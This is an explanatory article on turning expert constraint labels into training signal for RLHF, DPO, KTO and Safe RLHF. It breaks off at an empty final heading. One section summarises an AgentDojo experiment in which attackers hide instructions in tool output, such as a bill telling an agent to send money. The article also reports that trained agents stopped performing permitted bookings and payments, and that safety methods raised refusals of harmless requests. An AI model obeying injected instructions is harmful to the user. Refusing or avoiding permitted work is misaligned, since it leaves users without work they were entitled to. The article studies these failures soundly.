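# Expert constraint labels in RLHF and DPO, and what preference training captures poorly

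## What do RLHF and DPO learn from, and how does a constraint label differ?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about its answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, uses the same judgments in fewer steps. Both follow pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and both help turn that model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training after pretraining, called post-training, into instruction fine-tuning on sample answers, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF and DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, still describe RLHF as the dominant method for alignment,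 the effort to make a model behave as people intend.

RLHF and DPO learn mostly from comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A domain expert can often also contribute a constraint, which is a rule that an answer or action must not break, whatever its other merits. A constraint label is a judgment of whether a single answer breaks a single constraint. An answer that breaks a constraint is called a violation.

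In an invented example, an assistant answers patients' questions about medicines. The pharmacists who oversee it forbid it from telling patients who have missed a dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, to double the next dose, because that could cause bleeding. The assistant breaks this rule in 0.5% of its answers to missed-dose questions, which is its violation rate on this set of prompts.

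### How a preference pair comes about

OpenAI's InstructGPT project popularized the usual procedure. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful output. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 preference pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

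Other projects show two answers and ask for a grade. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, and that in practice almost everyone then reduces the grade to a chosen and a rejected answer. Some projects also collect reasons. The annotator guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, call for a justification of 10 to 50 words with each preference.

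Comparisons are useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. People are also poor at giving absolute scores. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still confidently pick the safer of two.

### From pairs to scores

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some account of how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

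$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

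Real preferences do not fit this model exactly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two departures. People's choices can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when a different quality decides each comparison. When annotators have different tastes, their individual preferences cannot be recovered from the pairs they label. Zhao treats the model as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss.

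That loss trains the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Write $r_\phi$ for the reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected answer (the loser), and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of preference pairs. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

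where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. If the reward model puts the chosen answer two points ahead, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the chosen answer two points behind, the pair adds about 2.13. Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula.

### From scores to a trained model

RLHF next adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. In this setting the language model is the policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability, under parameters $\theta$, of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier version, usually the model as it stood after instruction fine-tuning. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

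$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_p,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_p}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers, and the second is a penalty for departing from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model seldom gives. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned its scores from answers much like those of the reference model, and its scores are unreliable for very different answers.

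This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. If $\beta = 1$ and an answer advising a double dose scores three points below a correct answer, its odds relative to the correct answer fall by a factor of about 20. No finite score would reduce those odds to zero if the reference model gave the answer any chance at all, so the formula cannot exactly represent a strict "never".

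DPO starts from the same solution and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the equation to express the score through the policy. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the ideal policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's probability of the same answer. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

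Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for one prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and calling its ratio to the reference model $\rho_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

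Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy's implied scores rank incorrectly. The policy does not have to generate new answers during training.

### What a constraint label records

A full constraint label has seven fields. The table compares them with an ordinary preference pair, using the example of a patient who writes that she forgot last night's anticoagulant tablet.

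| Field | Constraint label | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The patient's question | The same question |
| Answer | One answer | Two answers |
| Rule | "Never advise doubling up after a missed anticoagulant dose" | None; the labeller weighs all qualities together |
| Verdict | Breaks the rule, or keeps it | One answer is chosen, the other rejected |
| Severity | Serious: the patient could bleed | At most, how much better the chosen answer is |
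| Place in the text | The sentence "take two tablets tonight" | None; the choice covers both answers whole |
| Reason | Two doses at once raise the risk of bleeding | Sometimes a short comment, which the standard loss ignores |

Many datasets contain only the first four fields, and a verdict is still useful on its own. The severity row is the easiest to misread. "Much better" measures the distance between two answers, not how dangerous either one is, so one harmless answer can be much better than another.

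Filling in the rule field takes some care. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank answers and also judge single answers on eleven yes-or-no points, including "Gives harmful advice" and whether the answer satisfied a constraint in the user's instruction. Earlier in the project they had asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they switched to narrower criteria because that question required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The pharmacists' rule is similarly narrow, though two pharmacists may still disagree about a borderline sentence. Ouyang and colleagues used the eleven judgments to evaluate the models, and the reward-model loss does not include them.

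Verdicts on single answers do have a natural loss of their own. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers that someone (or some program) has marked correct or incorrect one at a time, with no need for a second answer to the same prompt. Carried over to constraints, in its simplest form, a model gives each answer a score $s(x,y)$ and reads $\sigma(s(x,y))$ as the probability that the answer is a violation. With $v=1$ for a violation and $v=0$ for an answer that keeps the rule, the loss for one label is

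$$-\,v\log\sigma\big(s(x,y)\big) - (1-v)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x,y))\big).$$

This formula contains one score, where the preference loss contains a difference of two.

### The missing zero point

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to the patient's question the scores 2 and 1. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Now subtract ten from both. The scores are −8 and −9, the difference is still 1, and the probability is still 73%. The general proof, which Zhao gives, takes one line. For any number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt,

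$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore changes neither the preference probabilities nor the loss. Scores of 2 and 1 fit any set of pairs exactly as well as scores of −8 and −9, so a model can learn from pairs which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable. In the single-answer loss, moving $s$ from 2 to −8 lowers the probability of a violation from about 88% to about 0.03%, so the labels determine where zero lies. Cost models, which score how far an answer violates a constraint, place the boundary of what is permitted at zero. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) express a constraint as a cost that must stay at or below zero.

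The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so a positive score does not necessarily mean approval. Ouyang and colleagues chose theirs by shifting the scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged 0. More comparison data would not have determined the zero point, because according to *ResponseRank* (2025), Bradley-Terry scores are identifiable only up to an additive constant, even when comparisons link all the items in a set.

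Suppose the medicines assistant gives two answers to the patient's question, and both advise a double dose. One is curt. The other is warm and well organised, and reminds her to set an alarm. A labeller who has to choose would reasonably pick the warm one, and the dataset then gains a pair in which the chosen answer is a violation. That pair has the same form as a pair of safe answers that differ in tone. A pharmacist labelling the same two answers would record two violations.

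Rafailov and colleagues prove that score functions which differ only by a prompt-dependent shift lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so ranking answers doesn't require a zero point. But ranking isn't enough to apply the pharmacists' rule, because if every likely answer to a question breaks the rule, the optimal policy still moves towards the most preferred violation. Nobody can use the scores alone to decide when the assistant should withhold its answer and pass the patient to a human, either.

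Labellers can supply the zero point if the form lets them reject every answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a "reject all" option and fix its score at zero. To get an answer's score, divide how often labellers choose it by how often they reject the whole set, then take the logarithm. A positive score means the answer is acceptable. If 60% choose the answer and 20% reject everything, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Annotators for the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* can already mark "Neither response is valid", but only for egregious faults. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same option, but Rho and Lee report that its makers removed the examples marked this way before training.

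A rejection still records less than a constraint label, because it does not identify any rule the answer broke. Rho and Lee's threshold is a labeller's tolerance, which they expect to vary with the prompt, whereas a constraint is meant to hold however good the rest of the answer is. In his lecture, Lambert objects more generally that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although costs in engineering are measurable and often have clear bounds, while preferences are relative and unstable.

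### Can these labels be fed in?

A constraint label can be converted into a preference pair. If a pharmacist has marked an answer as a violation, it becomes the rejected answer, and an answer to the same question that keeps the rule, either found or newly written, becomes the chosen one. Both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss can use this pair like any other. Lambert points out that a reward model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers is still a Bradley-Terry model, whatever decided the winner. The pair omits the rule, the severity and location of the violation, the pharmacist's reason, and the judgment that the rejected answer was unacceptable in itself. It is still unclear how much of the expert's verdict survives the conversion.

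## How can constraint labels become training examples for DPO?

Suppose the medicines team already has preference pairs, and pharmacists label every answer in them as a violation or not. The label is $v_w$ for the answer the original labeller chose and $v_l$ for the one they rejected, with 1 again marking a violation. Each pair then falls into one of four cases, and someone has to decide how to handle each case before DPO can use the pair.

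### The four cases

If only the rejected answer violates a constraint, the pair can stay unchanged because the labeller's preference already agrees with the constraint. But if the preferred answer was warm and correct, and the rejected one was curt and advised a double dose, the update favours warmth as well as correctness, and the loss does not separate the two.

If only the chosen answer violates the constraint, the pair is in the wrong order. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) swaps the two answers. This makes the pair follow the rule, but it also reverses the labeller's opinion on everything else. If the violating answer was warm and the correct one curt, the model learns to be curt. Dropping the pair avoids this, but it discards a violation that a person found attractive, which is probably the kind most worth training against. As a baseline, Kim and colleagues trained DPO on data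 without any pairs whose chosen answer was a violation. They conclude that filtering isn't enough and that training also has to penalise the violations. Rewriting the violating answer takes more work but preserves more of what the labeller liked. The pharmacist corrects the offending sentence in the warm answer, and the corrected version is then marked as preferred to the original.

Published methods disagree most about pairs in which both answers violate a constraint. Kim and colleagues discard these pairs, arguing that an ideal policy would give both answers zero probability, so their order does not matter. This loses two expert labels per pair, on the questions where the model violates constraints most often. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pair but reverses its order, so that the less helpful answer is preferred. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness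 Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple baseline that prefers the less harmful answer, which requires judging how severe each violation is. None of these methods shows the model what it should have written. Adding one compliant answer would do so, and would create two pairs in which it is preferred to each violating answer.

When neither answer violates, the labeller's order stands. What disappears is the information that both answers were acceptable.

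| Who violates | Usual treatment | What the pair no longer records | When to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rejected answer | Keep | That the rule, and not style, should have decided | If the answers also differ a lot in style |
| Only the chosen answer | Swap | Why the labeller liked the violation | If the violation is otherwise the better answer |
| Both | Drop | Both verdicts, and perhaps the whole question | Almost always, if the expert has time |
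| Neither | Keep | That both answers are acceptable | No need |

In every case, the training example does not record where the violation occurred. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), which concerns models that write out their reasoning before answering, points out that a DPO pair covering the complete response can obscure a violation in the reasoning when the final answer is safe. Its remedy is to rank the reasoning and the answer separately.

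### Finding the missing half of a pair

The easiest way to get a compliant answer is to sample more answers to the same question from the model and have the pharmacist check them until one passes. If the model violates the constraint nine times in ten, eight new answers will include at least one compliant answer with a probability of about 57%. Resampling fails on questions where the model almost never complies. SafeDPO's mathematics has the same limitation, because Kim and colleagues assume that the reference model's total probability of giving a compliant answer is at least some fixed positive number on every prompt.

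The chosen answer can instead come from an improved model, with the original model's answer as the rejected one, as *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes. This ranks answers by which model wrote them, so a constraint label on each answer would still be useful. DPO on these pairs improved safety but made the text worse, so the published recipe fine-tunes on the improved model's answers before running DPO.

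An expert's edit has a mathematical advantage over both. A language model computes the log-probability of an answer as a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), and each term depends only on the text up to that point. If the corrected answer and the original share their first three sentences, the terms for those sentences cancel in DPO's difference. The comparison therefore starts at the corrected sentence. It also includes the text that follows, because the same closing words can have different probabilities after "take two tablets tonight" and after its replacement.

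Sometimes the compliant answer is easy to get and the violation is missing. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, produce the rejected answer by removing the constraint from the prompt. Take a request for a travel plan with a budget limit. The model answers the full request $x$, and separately answers a version $x_{\setminus C}$ with the budget deleted. If the first answer, $y$, passes the benchmark's success criterion, it becomes the chosen answer, and the answer to the shortened request, $y_{\setminus C}$, becomes the rejected one. Both then enter the ordinary DPO loss as answers to the full request:

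$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_{\setminus C})\big).$$

The recipe checks only the chosen answer, so DPO will train the model against a plan written without knowledge of the budget even if the plan happens to fit it. This would be a serious flaw for the medicines assistant. If the assistant advised a double dose in only 0.5% of its answers even without the rule in its instructions, 199 out of 200 "rejected" answers would be good, and a pharmacist would have to label them after all. The main result in *CARL*, a rise from 45.0% to 56.1% in travel plans that satisfy every constraint, comes from a reinforcement-learning version of the method and does not measure the effect of training on these pairs.

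### Adding the label to a paired loss

SafeDPO and BFPO keep the pair and let the constraint label alter the loss. Write $m_\theta$ for the gap that DPO widens, $\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$.

Kim and colleagues start from a hard constraint. They set the reward of every violation to minus infinity, and the ideal policy then gives violations a probability of exactly zero. Under such a reward a compliant answer always beats a violating one, so the keep, swap and drop rules follow from the theory. The loss on the converted pairs is

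$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m_\theta - v_l\,\Delta\big)\big],$$

where $v_l$ now refers to the loser after any swap, and $\Delta\ge 0$ is a safety margin. (Kim and colleagues write $v_l - v_w$, but after the conversion the winner never violates.) With $\Delta=0$ this is DPO on rearranged data. With a positive $\Delta$, the model has to separate a violation from a compliant answer by more before the training pressure eases. Suppose the gap has reached 2. Without a margin the pair then pulls on the model with a weight of about 0.12, and with a margin of 2 the weight is 0.5. Pairs without a violation are unaffected.

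Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The ideal gap between a compliant answer and a violation is infinite, so subtracting $\Delta$ does not change it. *BSO* (2026) makes the related criticism that the margin is a heuristic addition that does not follow from the objective. The "exactly zero" probability of a violation also holds only for the ideal solution. A real network trained for a finite time on a finite set of pairs still gives violations some probability, and only measuring the violation rate can show how much.

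BFPO replaces DPO's open-ended push with a target for the gap. Here $y_w$ is always the more helpful answer, whatever its label, and with the settings that Zhang and colleagues used the loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{0.5-1.5\,v_w+0.5\,v_l}{\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant that plays the part of $\beta$. The numerator is 1 when only the less helpful answer violates, 0.5 when neither does, −0.5 when both do, and −1 when only the more helpful answer does. A negative target makes the less helpful answer the winner.

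The value of −0.5 reflects Zhang and colleagues' view that a detailed harmful answer is worse than a vague one. This makes sense for instructions on committing a crime, where the detail causes the harm. It fits the pharmacists' rule less well. "Take two tablets tonight" is equally dangerous in a curt answer and a thorough one, so reversing the pair to prefer the curt answer mostly teaches the model to be curt.

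Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs about helpfulness and 30,000 with safety labels. When they prompted the trained models for harmful content, a classifier judged 39.7% of the replies harmless after DPO on a plain mix of the two datasets and 95.2% after BFPO. DPO on the safety data alone reached 96.9%, but its helpfulness score was 4.3, compared with 13.3 for BFPO.

Later comparisons found weaknesses in both methods. Liang and colleagues trained three open models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and had GPT-4o grade the results. On all three, BFPO scored lower on harmlessness than their simple baseline, which prefers the less harmful answer unless both are safe (5.9 against 6.5 on Llama-3.1-8B). Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compared methods across eight model families and found that DPO and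 SafeDPO were among the best at resisting harmful requests, but that both refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Both also lowered the probability of the chosen answers, which is called likelihood displacement. Cherednichenko and Klypa were promoting a rival method and tuned its settings while leaving the others at their published defaults, so their comparison may overstate the difference. The increase in refusals is still worth checking for, because an assistant that sends every missed-dose question to a human would never break the pharmacists' rule.

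### Training without pairs

A constraint label concerns one answer, so the closest fit is a loss that takes one answer at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, provide one. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses from a reference point. KTO needs a prompt, an answer, and a mark of desirable or undesirable. With "keeps the rule" as desirable, the loss for one answer is

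$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } v=0,\\[4pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\log\rho_\theta(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } v=1.\end{cases}$$

Training raises the probability of answers labeled compliant, relative to the reference model, and lowers that of answers labeled as violations. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's overall divergence from the reference model. The method estimates it with little computation by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts.

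A pair in which both answers violate a constraint now becomes two undesirable examples, so nothing has to be dropped or swapped. When neither answer violates a constraint, both become desirable, and the data no longer records the labeller's preference between them. The reference point measures how far training has moved the policy. It doesn't mark where the permitted answers end, so it doesn't supply the zero point that a reward model lacks.

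Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mostly on ordinary preference data, splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, with GPT-4 as the judge. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They also trained KTO on a public dataset with only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO beat the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples.

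That last result comes from a test with ten bad examples for each good one, so it doesn't directly show what happens when violations are rare. Out of 10,000 labelled answers from the medicines assistant, about 50 would be violations. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing weights so that the desirable side carries between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable side. Here, each violation would count about 130 to 200 times as heavily as each acceptable answer. They suggest shifting the balance further towards the undesirable side where avoiding harm matters most. At such weights, a few wrong labels could seriously harm training.

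In KTO, an example's influence fades as the policy's probability for it moves far from the reference point in either direction. When $\beta(\log\rho_\theta-z_0)$ reaches 5, the example has less than 3% of its maximum influence. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, but it can also lead training to ignore hard, correctly labelled examples, such as a violation that other training data has made much more likely. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly.

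Some work has applied KTO to safety labels. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) uses it, alongside fine-tuning and DPO, for Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, and modifies KTO's reference term to make training more stable.

### An experiment that varies the rejected examples

None of these comparisons isolates what the constraint label contributes. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) comes closest, because it holds the chosen examples fixed and changes only how the rejected ones are selected. The experiment uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, as an agent that calls tools to send money, book hotels or delete files. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns, such as a line in a bill telling the agent to send money to a stranger.

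The labels come from a verifier, a program that replays a trajectory (the full record of one attempt at a task) and marks each call that a security policy forbids. Yu and colleagues had written a one-page policy for each of three groups of tasks (banking, travel and workspace). In earlier work, they had used a language model and a set of automatic checks to turn these policies into the fixed rules that the verifier applies. One rule forbids payments to a recipient whom the user never named and who doesn't appear in the account history.

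Yu held out 30% of the user tasks and collected 2,351 scored trajectories on the rest. The model first learned to imitate 158 of its own trajectories that had completed the task without a violation. Yu then trained it with DPO on 113 pairs. In each pair, the chosen trajectory also completed the task without a violation, while the rejected one contained a violation and ended right after the first turn with a forbidden call. On held-out tasks, the share of trajectories with a violation fell from 37.2% before training to 28.8% after imitation and 10.3% after DPO. Successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, and the share of completed tasks rose slightly, from 35.5% to 39.9%.

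The other versions started from the same imitation-trained model and drew on the same chosen trajectories.

| Source of rejected trajectories | Pairs | Rejected trajectories with a violation | Violating trajectories after training | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (imitation only) | none | none | 28.8% | 5.5% |
| Failed tasks without a violation | 73 | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% |
| Any failed task | 93 | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% |
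| Successful attacks | 113 | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% |
| Violations found by the verifier | 113 | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

The model learned nothing about the policy from DPO when no rejected trajectory contained a violation. The smaller number of pairs doesn't explain this, because a single run with 73 verifier-selected pairs reached 6.2%.

The most instructive comparison is with a version whose rejected trajectories were successful attacks, according to the benchmark's own records. Training on them stopped attacks just as well, but more than a fifth of trajectories still broke the policy. Attack labels miss forbidden actions that fail to achieve the attacker's goal, but the verifier marks those too. The version trained on successful attacks had only one training run. On the 230 test cases that every version completed, the difference in the share of violating trajectories was 12.5 percentage points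 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 28.9).

Yu also tested whether it matters where the rejected trajectory stops. When the violations found by the verifier were cut at a random turn, 16.9% of trajectories had violations after training, compared with 9.2% in a matching run that cut them right after the forbidden call. On the 230 cases the runs shared, the difference was 6.9 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 17.3, so the benefit of the exact cut is likely but unproven. Cutting the attack-labelled trajectories at their first write action (one that changes something, such as a payment) made no clear difference.

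Violating trajectories fell from 31.9% to 20.2% to 10.3% as the share of violating examples rose from 0% to 55% to 100%, but only the 100% version used the exact cut. When every version used random cuts, going from 55% to 100% reduced violating trajectories from 19.5% to 16.9% in matching runs, or from 20.4% to 13.0% on the shared cases. Some of the drop from 20.2% to 10.3% therefore probably comes from showing the model where the violation occurs.

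The learning generalised to some extent. The share of violating trajectories fell from 37.7% to 11.0% under a style of attack absent from training. Training only on banking and travel tasks reduced the share from 34.8% to 16.7% on workspace tasks, which have their own rules.

### The agent that stopped booking

After training, the agent complied partly by avoiding actions. In the travel group, its success on held-out tasks that require a write action fell from 64.3% to zero, because those tasks required creating a calendar event and it never did. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 trajectories. These declines aren't visible in the average across the three groups because workspace tasks improved. On a separate airline benchmark, where the labels came from 16 hand-written rules, the DPO-trained agent committed no violations because it took no write actions in 60 simulations.

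Yu argues that the training data must show a guarded action in both permitted and forbidden contexts, or the model learns to avoid the tool. That can't be the full explanation, because the pool of safe travel trajectories already contained 25 legitimate calendar events. Rebalancing the rejected examples didn't restore performance on travel tasks either.

The verifier also made mistakes. It identified requests for changes by looking for any of twelve words or phrases, which didn't include "add", so it rejected a calendar event that the user had explicitly requested. In 26 of the 71 successful training trajectories that it marked as violating, it had rejected an action that the task required. Yu recommends running the verifier on the untrained model's trajectories before training to confirm that it rejects nothing the user requested, but the experiment used the faulty rules unchanged.

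This is a single-author preprint, and the program that selected the training examples also measured the result. The benchmark independently recorded a fall in successful attacks, which partly addresses this concern. But the policies were written with the benchmark's attacks in view, and several comparisons rest on one run. A smaller Qwen model showed a similar fall in violations, from 37.3% to 10.2%, but its task completion rate also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

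### With a pharmacist in place of the program

The need for real violations among the rejected examples should apply here too, because it depends on what the pairs contain, not on who judged them. A thousand pairs in which the rejected answer is vague or rude would probably do little to teach the anticoagulant rule. The case for recording the location is weaker but still reasonable, since marking a sentence takes a pharmacist little extra time once they have found the problem. The warning about avoidance also applies. Some patients are prescribed two tablets, so the training set needs answers that correctly tell them to take two. Without those answers, the model may learn to avoid the phrase.

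Encouragingly, 28 pairs were enough to bring violating trajectories down to 17.3% in one run, and an expert could write that many in a day or so. But finding violations to build the pairs from can take much longer when they are rare. Yu's program scored 2,351 trajectories at almost no cost, from a model that violated in more than a third of its test runs. At a violation rate of 0.5%, a pharmacist would have to read about 20,000 answers to find 100 violations.

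A program also labels the same action the same way every time, while a pharmacist may judge a borderline sentence differently on a different day. The program checks discrete actions with a named recipient or file, and advice in prose has no such fields. Correcting a pharmacist's errors takes longer, too. Once someone notices that "add" is missing from a word list, they can fix the rule and relabel every trajectory in minutes, but a pharmacist who has misunderstood the rule has to read the answers again.

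## How can constraint labels be kept separate from preferences during training?

SafeDPO and BFPO merge preferences and constraint labels into a single loss. Another approach trains one model on preferences and a second on constraint labels, and combines their scores only while training the policy. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models from safe reinforcement learning, in which a robot, for example, maximises a reward while keeping unwanted effects below set limits.

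### Two judgments, collected separately

The labels came from 70 crowdworkers, selected by a data-labelling firm from about 200 candidates. They marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The more helpful answer in a pair could therefore also be the more harmful one, and both could be unsafe.

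The safety mark is a constraint label, though a broad one. Judging that an answer poses no risk in any of 14 categories takes more judgment than applying the pharmacists' rule about double doses, and the single mark doesn't show which category of risk an unsafe answer fell into.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

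### A cost model with a zero point

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks together train a cost model, $C_\psi(x,y)$. Write $y_h$ for the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_s$ for the safer one, and let $s$ be +1 for a violation and −1 for a compliant answer. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C_\psi(x,y_h)-C_\psi(x,y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C_\psi(x,y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_s\,C_\psi(x,y_s)\big).$$

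The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The other two terms use one label each, and they are small when violations have positive costs and compliant answers have negative costs.

Like the single-answer loss for constraint labels, these two terms set the zero point, which comparisons don't determine. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero.

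Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because $k$ answers to a prompt yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. In their example, five answers are enough to push the score of an answer labelled safe above zero.

Comparisons can push a compliant answer's cost above zero if training uses each label only once. The loss in *Safe RLHF* instead uses an answer's label once for every pair that contains the answer. Suppose $k$ compliant answers are all compared with one another, and set the cost of the most harmful one to zero. Each of its $k-1$ comparisons then pushes the cost up with a gradient of at most one half, and each of its $k-1$ label terms pushes it down with a gradient of exactly one half. The cost therefore can't settle above zero as long as the labels are consistent and the model can score each answer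 freely. A real network has less freedom, because changing one score also changes others.

The Safe RLHF cost model makes many errors in practice. Pandit and colleagues gave it 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF, and it classified only 94 as safe. Their own classifier labeled 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The cost model therefore rejected more than 600 answers that experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to trigger words such as "dangerous", which can appear in a refusal as easily as in harmful advice. The prompts came from their own test set, but the difference was just as large on XSTest, a public benchmark containing both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

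Pandit and colleagues train their classifier on labels alone, using 2,500 prompts and answers that people marked safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier as the source of costs, but it improved harmlessness much less than their combined cost model. Because Pandit and colleagues changed the data, the cost model and the penalty at once, it is still unclear whether the harmlessness comparisons help.

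### A price on violations

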